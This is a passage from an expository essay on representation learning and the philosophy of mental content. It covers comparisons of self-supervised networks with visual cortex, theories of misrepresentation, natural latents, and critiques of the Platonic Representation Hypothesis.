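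Yerxa and colleagues compared the stages of their network with recordings from 102 neurons in V1 (the primary visual cortex), and from 103 in V2 and 211 in V4, two later areas. The network predicted responses in all three areas better than a supervised network of the same general design. It recognised ordinary photographs less accurately, but on distorted ones a classifier built on its V2 stage made errors more like people's. The researchers did not test an autoencoder, so their results support learning from agreement but do not show that it works better than reconstruction.

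Generative models have done better with motion. Mineault and colleagues trained a network on simulated drone footage to estimate the drone's movement, with the true movement as the target. According to xcorr, the network came to resemble the dorsal stream, the visual pathway sensitive to motion. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* describes a variational autoencoder that recovered the true motion factors without using them as training targets, and predicted neurons' responses better than the supervised network did. The training data and architecture also differed, so the objective may not explain the whole improvement, but no simple ranking of objectives fits the results for both pathways.

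### Dendrites as teachers

None of these networks can test SINBAD's more specific claim that the main dendrites of a single pyramidal cell learn from one another until their contributions match.

Vafidis and Rangel model a simpler arrangement, in which the cell body teaches a distant dendrite. Their model explains conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that a bell predicts food. Food drives the cell body directly, while the bell reaches the dendrite. Each connection to the dendrite changes by

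ΔW = η [ f(V_s) − f(p′V_d) ] P

where V_s and V_d are the voltages of the cell body and the dendrite, f converts voltage to a firing rate, and p′ allows for the signal's weakening on its way along the dendrite. P is the incoming signal at the connection, and η sets the speed and direction of learning according to how surprising the outcome was. If food makes the cell fire 20 times a second and the dendrite's voltage predicts only 5, the bell's connections strengthen. Learning stops when the bell alone produces the response to food. In simulation, the network learned 16 such pairs within 500 trials.

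Vafidis and Rangel cite experimental support for a very similar rule. This makes part of SINBAD more believable, because it suggests that one part of a cell can train another. The rule also avoids Usher's objection about counting dendrites, since it compares the cell's firing with a local voltage and doesn't divide by the number of dendrites.

But the training goes only one way, because the food signal is fixed from the start and the dendrite learns to predict it. In SINBAD, the dendrites train each other, and none starts with the correct output. An experiment that supports the one-way rule therefore does not show that mutual training would settle on a hidden cause. To test SINBAD itself, researchers would need to change the input to one main dendrite and check whether connections on another adjust towards a shared output.

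In a related proposal by the neuroscientist William Phillips and colleagues, inputs near a pyramidal cell's body largely determine what the cell signals, and inputs to its distant dendrites amplify that signal when the context supports it. A faint edge would produce a stronger response if it continued a line visible elsewhere in the image, but the context alone would produce little response.

Pyramidal cells have a mechanism for amplifying signals that separate sources confirm. When a spike travels back from the cell body and meets input arriving at the distant dendrites, the cell can fire a burst instead of a single spike. This fits the view that a representation should track causes, since signals confirmed by separate sources are more likely to have a common cause in the world. However, the burst is a response at a given moment, and a cell could produce it without having learned from agreement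 between its dendrites.

### Why a match does not reveal the objective

Most of the cortical comparisons predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many network units. Yerxa and colleagues point out that two networks could give identical predictions for every image even if one carried the relevant signal in a single unit and the other spread it over all of them. Limiting the sum to a few units separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In V1, an untrained network came close to the supervised one only when the sum could include hundreds of units.

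Much of a network's resemblance to the brain can come from its design rather than its training. Supervised training improved predictions of V1 only modestly over random weights, and hand-designed filters did better than any of the learned networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that different architectures matched human visual areas equally well once trained and fitted to the brain data. This suggests that the networks' shared features, such as layers of local nonlinear filters, matter more than their differences.

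Different objectives can also favour the same representation. Mikulasch and Zenke showed that some networks that never produce an image still fit the distribution of their inputs, so even if such a network matched the brain perfectly, we wouldn't know whether the brain reconstructs anything. Storrs and colleagues note that V1 cells in macaques seem to have their characteristic responses at birth, which suggests that some of the learning happened during evolution and that an objective need not operate within one lifetime.

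Studying how the brain learns gives better evidence about its objective than comparing finished representations. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, studied learning from successive views, the principle behind Stone's rule. They found that changes in IT neurons predicted how people's object recognition changed after unlabelled visual experience. This is evidence that the brain learns from views close together in time, although a system that also reconstructed its input could do the same. A better test would show people images in which the feature that changes the most pixels is unpredictable, while a faint feature stays constant over time. A code limited to a few variables should favour the conspicuous feature if the brain minimises pixel error, and the faint one if it learns from agreement over time.

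## What an internal state represents and when it is wrong

The cortical cell from earlier, which has come to respond to cats, fires at a dog that looks like a cat in poor light. Calling this a mistake assumes that the cell represents cats and not whatever makes it fire. Philosophers call the problem of justifying that assumption the disjunction problem.

What counts as an error depends on the standard of success. Under the reconstruction standard, a system that accurately reproduces the dim image has made no error, whatever the animal was. The cell's response to the dog is an error under the source-tracking standard, but only if something makes the cell's activity represent cats. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what makes activity represent one thing rather than another, and not all of their accounts count this response as an error.

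### The source that trained the cell

Ryder begins with an imaginary machine, the automatic scale modeller. It takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould, fills it with a substance that hardens, and ejects a small model. Suppose the machine wanders about on its own, comes across an aeroplane, the Spirit of St. Louis, and produces a model of it, although nobody intended to make one. It is a model of that plane because the plane served as the template and the machine's function is to copy the shape of whatever it takes in. This function also determines which features of the model represent anything. If the model happened to share the plane's pattern of densities, that would be an accident, because the machine does not copy density.

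The machine can also get the plane wrong. If a rock falls in through the output door and leaves a lump on the model, the rock has affected the model's shape, but not by the route the designers intended. The result is therefore a bad model of the plane rather than a model of the rock.

Ryder thinks the cortex is a machine of this kind, which evolution designed to model sources of correlation. A cell's template is the source that explains how its dendrites came to match. Suppose the dog appears while the cell is still tuning to cats, and three of the cell's five dendrites match. The learning rule then adjusts one of the other two towards a function that picks out that dog in that light, and away from one that picks out cats. The cell's matching gets worse until further encounters with cats bring the dendrite back. The dog affected the cell as the rock affected the model. Cats explain the matching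 the cell has achieved, so the cell represents cats, and its response to the dog was an error.

If the same cell had been repeatedly exposed to dogs and eventually tuned to them, it would represent dogs instead. If cats and dogs both explained its matching, it would be what Ryder calls equivocal, treating two kinds as one. It is less clear how many dogs this would take. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories that base content on an agent's evolution or learning have persistent difficulty assigning definite contents while leaving room for error. To count the dog as an error, Ryder has to discount an encounter that shaped the cell, and so needs a principled way to decide which encounters to discount.

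### The cause a cell is most informative about

Usher agrees that the cell represents cats, but for a different reason. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, reduce the proposal to two conditions. For the cat cell, they are

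P(cell fires | cat) > P(cell fires | any other kind of thing)
P(cat | cell fires) > P(cat | any other cell fires)

The upper condition compares kinds of thing, while the lower one compares cells. A cell that fires at all mammals might respond most strongly to cats, but it wouldn't represent them, because the firing of another cell, the cat cell, is better evidence that a cat is present.

A cell can meet these conditions and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose it fires at 80% of cats and 10% of dogs, and there are 20 dogs for every cat. Among 100 cats and 2,000 dogs, it fires at 80 cats and 200 dogs, so five out of seven responses are errors. The cell still represents cats, because a cat is much more likely than a dog to make it fire. Usher measures this with the mutual information between two particular events, here the firing and the presence of a cat. The cell fires at 13.3%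 of all the animals, so the value is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.133), or about 2.6 bits. For dogs it is −0.4 bits, which means a dog is less likely when the cell fires than it was before. On this account, errors are a normal part of sorting things with noisy cells and don't require a malfunction.

Eliasmith (2005) defends a similar theory in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, in which a cell refers to the set of causes on which its activity depends most over all stimulus conditions. At dusk the cat cell's activity may depend most on this dog, but over all conditions it depends most on cats. Eliasmith therefore counts the cell's response to the dog as an error, because the cell still refers to cats. The cell does not represent "cats or this dog" either, because over all conditions the dog is more strongly related to the activity of the animal's dog cell than to that of its cat cell.

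Eliasmith also treats error as a matter of degree. Someone who has just seen a black dog can say correctly that it was black, but will eventually choose the wrong shade from a set of colour samples. Whether that counts as misrepresenting the dog depends on how much precision we demand.

Lighting is a problem for statistical accounts. If the cell fires at 95% of cats in good light but only 80% of cats overall, its best match is "cat in good light". Its response to a cat at dusk would then be an error too. Eliasmith can answer that the comparison is made across lighting conditions, so the light can't also be part of the content. But this requires deciding which variables count as conditions. Ryder (2009) points out in *Problems of representation II* that good light helps people recognise a tuba but stops them seeing stars. To choose the right conditions, we would already need to know what the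 state represents.

Artiga and Sebastián raise another objection, using the example of a harmless fly that has evolved to look like a honeybee. Suppose a predator has a cell that makes it avoid both. Bees might then evolve to look less like typical bees, so that the flies trigger the cell more reliably than the bees do. The cell could then no longer represent bees under Usher's conditions. But the predator passes up an easy meal whenever the cell fires, which is hard to explain unless the cell represents bees or danger. This is a serious problem for a purely statistical account, because statistics about what triggers the cell don't include the fact that bees sting. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that such accounts need to include functions or be replaced by accounts that do.

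### Whether biological function does any work

Usher thinks that Ryder's appeal to function adds nothing. If its initial random connections had been different, the cat cell could have become a dog cell and been just as useful for prediction. The cell may have evolved to help with prediction, but that can't explain why it represents cats and not dogs. Usher concludes that such cells represent the things they interacted with during learning.

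This argument shows that natural selection can't settle whether the cell represents cats or dogs. But Usher's replacement is too simple, because the cell also interacted with the dog. Ryder's rule that only what explains the matching counts gives a reason to exclude the dog. One could adopt this rule without mentioning evolution, since matching is a fact about dendrites. But evolution gives a reason to regard matching as something the cell is supposed to achieve, and therefore to call a departure from it an error.

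Usher supports the statistical account with an experiment by Freedman and colleagues, who trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then changed the task. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Usher argues that a theory based on history should imply that these cells still represent cats, because they responded to cats for longest. Ryder's theory need not imply this, because cats stop being a cell's template once they no longer explain its matching. Usher answers that a historical theory that follows the change this way is really using the cell's present performance to determine its content. The two theories would then differ mainly about cells partway through such a change.

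### A place in the whole model

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, hold that a generative model as a whole represents the world, because the dependences among its parts resemble the causal relations among things in the world. Each part gets its content from its place in that structure, not from a separate link to one cause. In the example, activity in the cat cell makes the model predict whiskers and meowing, and other parts of the model raise or lower the probability it assigns to a cat depending on the setting. These connections fit cats better than dogs, so the cell still represents cats when it fires at the dog.

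The animal might instead have only one state for cats and dogs. Kiefer and Hohwy discuss a similar case with dogs and sheep and conclude that the animal misrepresents the world, although it seems ignorant rather than mistaken, since a dog is indeed either a cat or a dog. In their example, the system describes each feature with a single bell curve. If cats weigh about 4 kg, dogs weigh about 20 kg, and the two are equally common, the curve for weight is centred on 12 kg, which few animals of either kind weigh. At dusk the combined state may predict the input as well as separate states would, but over time it predicts worse. Having one state for both kinds is different from being unsure which kind is present.

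Usher doubts that relations between concepts can define their content, because those relations change a great deal during a person's life while the content seems to stay the same. If relations do define content, then when an animal learns that cats climb trees, the content of its cat state changes, strictly speaking. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that the contents of a model's parts depend on one another, but they treat structural resemblance as a matter of degree, so a small change in the model may change those contents only slightly. This makes the change in content easier to accept, but it leaves unclear when two animals have the same concept.

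### Error inside and outside the model

Kiefer and Hohwy define two measures of error. Internal error compares the guess of the recognition model, r, with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the system's own generative model, q:

internal error = KL( r(z | x) ‖ q(z | x) )

Suppose x is the dim image of the dog, and the only possibilities are a cat and a dog. If the recognition model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the posterior gives it 0.6, the internal error is

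0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.23 nats

A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and is about 1.44 bits.

External error compares the posterior with the probabilities that hold in the world, c:

external error = KL( q(z | x) ‖ c(z | x) )

Here c is the real share of cats and dogs among the animals that produce such an image. The table shows both errors, in nats, for three cases.

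| Recognition model: cat | Model's posterior: cat | Real share of cats | Internal error | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can measure internal error because it has both distributions involved. For example, the generative model might treat cats and dogs as equally common, and give this image a probability of 0.003 if the animal is a cat and 0.002 if it is a dog. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability of 0.6 that the animal is a cat. Training a large model can reduce the error without this calculation by raising the evidence lower bound. To measure external error, someone has to know which animals produced the images. Kiefer and Hohwy say that an outside observer could do this in principle, though with difficulty.

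Removing internal error can make external error worse. When both models learn together, either the recognition model's probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 to match the posterior, or the posterior can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 to match the recognition model. In the second case, the internal error falls from 0.23 to 0, but the external error grows from 0.19 to 0.79.

Kiefer and Hohwy expect the two errors to decrease together over time because inputs from the world correct the model. If the supposed cat barks, for example, the model has to change. But inputs can correct only mistakes that affect predictions. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this when discussing an older measure by Hinton and Sejnowski, which compares the inputs a model would generate with those the world produces. They consider the measure inadequate because two very different sets of causes could produce the same inputs, although they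 call the chance of this negligible in real cases. The identifiability results suggest the chance is not negligible, because a model with rotated latent variables can fit equally well. Agreement between a system's recognition and generative models is therefore weak evidence that either represents the real causes.

In the last row of the table, nine out of ten such images do come from cats, and both errors are zero even though this animal is a dog. The errors measure how well probabilities match over many occasions, not whether the model is right about one animal. Kiefer and Hohwy treat choosing a false hypothesis as a separate kind of misrepresentation, like misplacing yourself on an accurate map. They expect it to be rare when the model's structure is right, but no learner can avoid it entirely if cats and dogs sometimes produce the same image.

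External error also can't determine what a state represents, because we have to know which of the model's variables stands for cats before we can compare its probability of a cat with the actual probability. Kiefer and Hohwy use structural resemblance to identify what a variable stands for, so the accuracy of their error measures depends on their account of content.

### Preserving the structure of the input

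In *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, Moisl also bases content on resemblance. Moisl wants to explain how a physical system could have states that are about something without an outside interpreter to give them meaning. The proposed system has one autoencoder for spoken words, another for images, and a network that associates the two. According to Moisl, the hidden states are about the world because the similarities among them mirror the similarities among things in the world.

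Moisl tested an autoencoder on 26 letters, each drawn on a grid of 12 by 12 pixels. Moisl compared the distances between pairs of letters in the pixels with their distances in the hidden layer, for hidden layers of 1 to 200 units. The correlation was strong from about 25 units upwards and levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95. Moisl acknowledges that experiments like this are not a proof, that deeper networks remain untested, and that the model does not cover abstract ideas such as truth.

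The experiment shows that an autoencoder can preserve the structure of its inputs, but not that the inputs have the same structure as the things that produced them. At dusk, the dog's image resembles images of cats, so a code that preserves the structure of its inputs places the dog among the cats. If we judge the code only by whether it preserves that structure, we have no reason to call this placement an error.

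The two sensors from earlier, x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, show how much the two kinds of structure can differ. Raising both causes by 1 moves the sensor readings a distance of 4.24, while raising one cause by 1 and lowering the other by 1 moves them only 1.41. In a code that tracks the causes, made of s₁ and s₂, both changes have a length of 1.41, so the code distorts the input's distances. The two principal components each mix the causes but preserve those distances exactly, so they are the better representation by Moisl's test.

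### Whether similarity is too cheap

Even the right kind of resemblance may not be enough to make one thing represent another. Any two things resemble each other in some respect, and a plane resembles a model of it as much as the model resembles the plane, yet only the model represents anything. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* (Williams, 2018) defends a theory based on similarity and describes how philosophers dismissed such theories for much of the twentieth century.

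Ryder argues that resemblance counts as representation only when a thing is supposed to have it, so a rock that happens to be shaped like the Spirit of St. Louis does not represent the plane. Kiefer and Hohwy instead require that a system exploit the resemblance and depend on it for success. A rat finds its way through a maze because activity in its hippocampus matches the layout, while nothing uses the rock's resemblance to the plane. Williams similarly argues that if the brain's predictions succeed because its models are accurate, the models' resemblance to what they model helps explain what the animal can do.

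This reply excludes the rock, but it helps Moisl less. The hidden layer affects the network's output, but when the network only copies its input, success depends on how closely the output resembles that input. Associating images with words would be a better test, because the network's output would be false if it labeled the dog a cat.

### Signals closer than the cat

The cat cell responds to cats only indirectly. A cat reflects light, the light forms an image in the eye, and other cells pass signals on. The cell may be more closely related to one of these intermediate signals than to the cat. Suppose 84% of cats produce a cat-like image, and such an image makes the cell fire 95% of the time. If nothing else makes it fire, it responds to 0.84 × 0.95, or about 80%, of cats. By Usher's conditions, the image is a better candidate than the cat for what the cell represents. If the cell does represent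 cat-like images, it was correct to fire at the dog, because the dog produced one.

In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga raise this problem for signals inside the brain. A cell that responds to red moving objects depends on other cells that respond to motion, and those cells should predict its firing at least as well as the objects do. Eliasmith avoids this by counting only causes outside the nervous system as referents. That excludes the motion cells, but not the pattern of light that reaches the eye.

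Ryder's *Models in the Brain* claims that SINBAD cells do not typically represent such nearby signals, and the matching rule may explain why. If one dendrite receives information about how a cat looks and another about how it sounds, the cat can explain why the two go together, but the light can't. This is a better answer than simply excluding certain causes, though it works best for cells that receive several kinds of evidence. It also doesn't settle which link in the causal chain to choose, which depends partly on what counts as a true cause.

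### Which disputes matter for training

A creature that formed by accident from molecules in a swamp could have exactly the same brain as an ordinary animal. Its cat cell would have no learning history and therefore no template, so on Ryder's theory the cell would represent nothing and could not be wrong about the dog. Usher finds this implausible, because the creature could recognise cats as well as the ordinary animal could. Ryder replies that the creature's brain would still have the same structure as its surroundings, which could explain why its behaviour succeeds even if its states have no content. Kiefer and Hohwy's account bases content on the structure of the present model, so it would seem to give those states content at once.

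This dispute does not affect how to train a network. Two networks with the same weights and design respond identically to every input, whatever their histories, so no training objective could favour one over the other. The same is true of the dispute over whether natural selection gives a cell its function. It also doesn't matter for training whether a cat cell represents both cats and animals that look and behave exactly like cats but have a different hidden nature, because a network could not learn to distinguish them from any input. Ryder wants a concept of a kind to exclude such lookalikes, while Usher sees no difference in content if nobody can tell them apart.

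Whether a state should represent cats or cat-like images affects how it should be trained. If images are enough, a designer can use pictures from one camera and reward accurate reconstruction. If the state has to represent cats, the training data should show the same animals under different conditions, such as daylight and dusk, or include sounds that accompany the pictures. The dispute over structure also affects the choice of method. A designer who only wants to preserve distances between inputs can use principal component analysis, but one who wants a separate variable for each cause needs a method that can find the right rotation.

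Designers need to test a trained network for external error as well as internal error. Low internal error shows that the network's recognition model agrees with its generative model, but not that the network identifies cats correctly. Checking that requires knowing what a sample of the animals really were, so designers need labels for testing even if the network learned without them.

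## Whether there is one set of true causes

To test a network against the true causes of its inputs, a designer has to know what those causes are. This is hard even for the photographs of the cup and the lamp, because each photograph is the last step in a long chain of events. Someone put the cup on the left, the cup reflected the lamp's light, a lens focused the light, and a sensor turned it into pixel values. The person's decision, the cup's position and the pattern of light on the sensor all helped to produce the picture, so each could reasonably be called its hidden cause.

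The cat cell raised the same problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The recovery theorems do not help, because they identify a cause only up to changes such as a change of units. If the cup slides along a line in front of a fixed camera, its position on the table and the position of its image on the sensor differ by such a change, so a latent variable that tracks one also tracks the other. The two positions stop corresponding in this way only when something else in the chain varies, for example when the camera moves.

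The same system can also have several good descriptions. Suppose a stereo amplifier has one knob for volume and another for balance, and two microphones record the sound in the room. The hidden causes could be the levels of the left and right speakers or the volume and balance, since each pair determines the other. If the listener turns the knobs independently, the speaker levels will usually be correlated, so a method for finding independent causes will favour volume and balance. If the same speakers in the same room each have their own knob instead, the method will favour the speaker levels.

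A more radical objection is that latent variables cause nothing. If physical laws acting on particles produce everything that happens, the cup's position is only a summary of where its atoms are. A network's latent variable is even further from being a cause, because it describes the scene at the moment the picture shows, and a cause has to come before its effect. In some generative models, the latent variable does not describe a scene at all. A diffusion model, for example, starts from pure noise and turns it into a picture step by step.

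This is right about latent variables, but the source-tracking standard only requires a latent variable to correspond to something that caused the input, not to cause the input itself. The cup's position qualifies, since the cup was on the left before its light reached the camera. Summaries can also predict well. A thrown ball's centre of mass follows a smooth curve, although nobody can predict how the ball's atoms jostle. The ball's current position and velocity predict where it will be next, but a single sharp photograph doesn't reveal its velocity. But there are endless possible summaries, and a realist needs a reason to prefer the cup's centre of mass to, say, the average position of the cup and half the lamp.

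### Kinds with a common explanation

One reason to prefer some variables is that they support induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Ryder draws on an account by the philosophers Richard Boyd, Hilary Kornblith and Ruth Millikan, in which a kind is a cluster of correlated properties together with the source of their correlation. Water is clear, is liquid in certain conditions and dissolves certain substances, all because of its molecular structure. If one sample dissolves salt, the next probably will too, because it has the same structure. But finding that one 300-gram object is porcelain gives no reason to expect the next 300-gram object to be porcelain.

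Millikan extends the account beyond things found in nature. Screwdrivers share properties because they serve the same function, and copies of a coat of arms share properties because people copied them. Ryder includes kinds of events, such as Halloween.

This partly answers the causal-chain objection, because the cup explains how it looks, feels and sounds, as the cat did for the cat cell. Ryder points out that a kind differs from any subset of its signs, since another liquid could be clear and drinkable without being water. The account also gives a reason to choose "gold" as a variable over "gold in good light". Anyone who knows about gold and about good light already knows what to expect of gold in good light, so the combination needs no variable of its own.

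But the account does not produce a single list of causes. Mallards, ducks and birds are all clusters that have an explanation, so three networks could each track a different one and all be right. A realist can accept this and still hold that most possible groupings, such as everything that weighs 300 grams, are not real kinds.

A single set of true causes is harder to identify for quantities than for kinds. Gamella and colleagues controlled the light in their tunnel by setting the brightness of red, green and blue, so they counted those three as true causes. Hue, saturation and overall brightness would describe the same light equally well, and the account of kinds does not determine which three variables a network should recover.

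### Fitting only what is observable

An empiricist can avoid these questions by requiring less of a model. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims only for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. On this view, called constructive empiricism, a physicist can accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

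Under the reconstruction standard, a successful model's latent variables need not correspond to anything, which is similar to van Fraassen's view of electrons. Models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures, and this supports both positions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) credits the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising this problem. The models with rotated latent variables are mathematical examples of it.

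The parallel breaks down over what counts as observable. Van Fraassen counts whatever people could perceive with their unaided senses from the right place, including the moons of Jupiter, which an astronaut could see from close up. Cups and lamps are also observable in this sense, so a constructive empiricist believes in them, but a network receives only pixels and the cup is hidden from it. An empirically adequate theory must also be right about every observable event, whether or not anyone records it. A generative model could match the photographs from one camera perfectly and still give no prediction, or a wrong one, for the view from the other side of the table. Matching the inputs is therefore much weaker than empirical adequacy.

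Doubts about things nobody can see with the naked eye, such as electrons, are no reason to doubt that a network could track a cup or the settings of the light tunnel, which its builders could read. These doubts matter more when a latent variable is supposed to stand for something nobody can perceive unaided, such as a process inside a cell.

### Variables that survive a change of model

Wentworth and Lorell propose a way to pick out good variables without a list of true causes. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, x₁ and x₂, but may use different latent variables, z_A and z_B. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given its value:

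q(x₁, x₂ | z) = q(x₁ | z) q(x₂ | z)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also meets a redundancy condition, which is that either part alone determines it:

z_A = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂)

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one portion from those in a distant portion.

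Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice has a natural latent, Bob's variable determines its value, whichever variable Bob uses. By mediation, x₁ and x₂ are independent once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, so f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂) are independent too. But both always equal Alice's variable, and two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. Alice's variable therefore has just one value for each value of Bob's.

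They also proved that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use x₁ itself as a latent variable, because x₁ trivially satisfies mediation, and then Alice's variable would have to be a function of x₁. The same argument applies to x₂, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

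The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Someone who sees only the second batch of flips has, on average, just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

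Natural latents do not always exist. In the earlier example of two patches with noisy depth readings, the readings are independent given depth, but neither reading determines depth. With a variance of 1 for depth and 0.25 for the noise, one reading leaves a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the estimate of depth. Averaging 100 independent readings in each patch would cut this to 0.05. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into large chunks, such as the first 500 and the last 500 rolls of a die.

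Even when the conditions for a natural latent hold exactly, they determine what information the parts share but not how to divide it into variables. If two patches both reveal depth and brightness exactly, and share nothing else, then depth and brightness together form a natural latent. Depth alone does not, because the patches would still have brightness in common. The sum and difference of depth and brightness carry the same information as the pair, so together they also form a natural latent.

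The natural latent also depends on which parts are chosen. Two patches of one photograph share the effects of the camera's exposure, which also misled modules trained to agree. Their natural latent could be the picture's brightness, one of the intermediate links that made the causal chain a problem.

### Two listeners

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns translation between Alice and Bob, who could both be wrong. In a 2023 talk on *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Luigi Gresele distinguished agreement from truth using two problems. In the cocktail-party problem, microphones record several people talking at once, and the task is to recover each voice. In the independent-listeners problem, two listeners, also called Alice and Bob, each process the same recordings, and the question is whether their results match. Gresele notes that both listeners might fail to separate the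 voices, and that there may be no clear correct answer.

If Alice and Bob both apply principal component analysis to the two sensors from earlier, they will agree perfectly on the sum and difference of the causes, but neither will have recovered any individual cause.

Agreement is still evidence of truth if learners that were wrong would probably have disagreed. Suppose we give two networks a 50% chance of having found the true causes, and they would agree 90% of the time if they had. If they would agree only 10% of the time if they hadn't, agreement raises the probability to 90%. If a shared design would make them agree 60% of the time even when wrong, agreement raises it only to 60%.

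### Do images and text lead to the same place?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper relates this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

Their mathematical argument imagines a world of separate events, each of which produces one picture and one sentence. A contrastive network learns codes whose similarity reflects how much more often two observations occur close together than they would by chance:

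f(x_a) · f(x_b) = log [ P(x_a, x_b) / ( P(x_a) P(x_b) ) ] + constant

If every event has its own picture and its own sentence, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. A network trained on images and one trained on text therefore learn the same similarities.

This argument establishes less about reality than the hypothesis suggests. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that an event could be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. Rotating all the codes also leaves their similarities unchanged, so two networks can agree on every similarity without having a separate variable for any cause. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that they can't converge to reality, because reality is not a representation. Representations could still converge to a model of how events are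 distributed, which is closer to what Huh and colleagues have in mind. They also accept that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. For example, no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech.

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision network and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then calculated what fraction of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the average fraction reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, and perfect agreement 1.

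Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several measures of similarity give wider networks higher scores even when their codes are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher when researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure the scores expected by chance. After the correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

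*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) made the neighbour test harder by adding candidates. A vision network and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 pairs but 0.008 with 15 million, while two networks for the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a large collection, the vision network may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car. Agreement stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the networks do share broad categories.

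A car's pose and its model both affect a photograph, and the two networks give them different weight, so their disagreement about details does not show that either is wrong. If there are many real causes, learners can differ without making a mistake. Agreement between learners does not prove that they have found the true causes either.

Captions also affect the result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models' general-knowledge test scores with their agreement with a vision network. The correlation was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on subtle distinctions that match human judgements.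 We would expect this if both kinds of model had found real causes, but also if both had learned what interests the people who take photographs and write captions.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, went beyond similarity scores by changing what networks do. For each word, they estimated which direction in a network's internal activity most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation from these directions in a language model trained only on text to those in a network that answers questions about images. They then took two words left out of the fit, subtracted the language model's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", and rotated the result. When they added this to the second network's code for a photograph of a dog, the network answered "elephant".

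Similar rotations worked with image classifiers that had never received text, which is strong evidence that the networks use their internal directions in similar ways. But the classifiers had learned from photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 named categories, so some of the agreement could come from the way those people categorize things.

The training method can produce agreement too. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) proved that two networks whose layers compute only weighted sums learn the same representation, up to a rotation, when trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little after each small batch of examples. This holds even when the networks differ in size and are trained on different data. According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), almost all the solutions with the lowest possible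 error lack this agreement, so it comes from the training method rather than the low error.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike before training (a similarity score of 0.864) than after it (0.612). Some of the measured similarity may be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity can't come from having discovered the same reality. Landau and Keren argue that alignment alone cannot determine what networks represent. Two networks could be equally aligned whether both tracked a dog or both tracked the light from it.

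### Stable and correct

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, put the difference between agreement and truth into mathematical terms. Let f and f′ be encoders from two training runs that both reached the lowest possible error, u(x) the true causes of input x, and h a simple transformation such as a rotation. The representation is statistically identifiable, to within an error ε, if for any two such runs there is an h for which

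‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for essentially every input. It is structurally identifiable if for every such run there is an h for which

‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε

Two runs that both match the true causes must also roughly match each other, so structural identifiability implies stability. But runs can match each other without matching the true causes, as the two listeners who used principal component analysis show.

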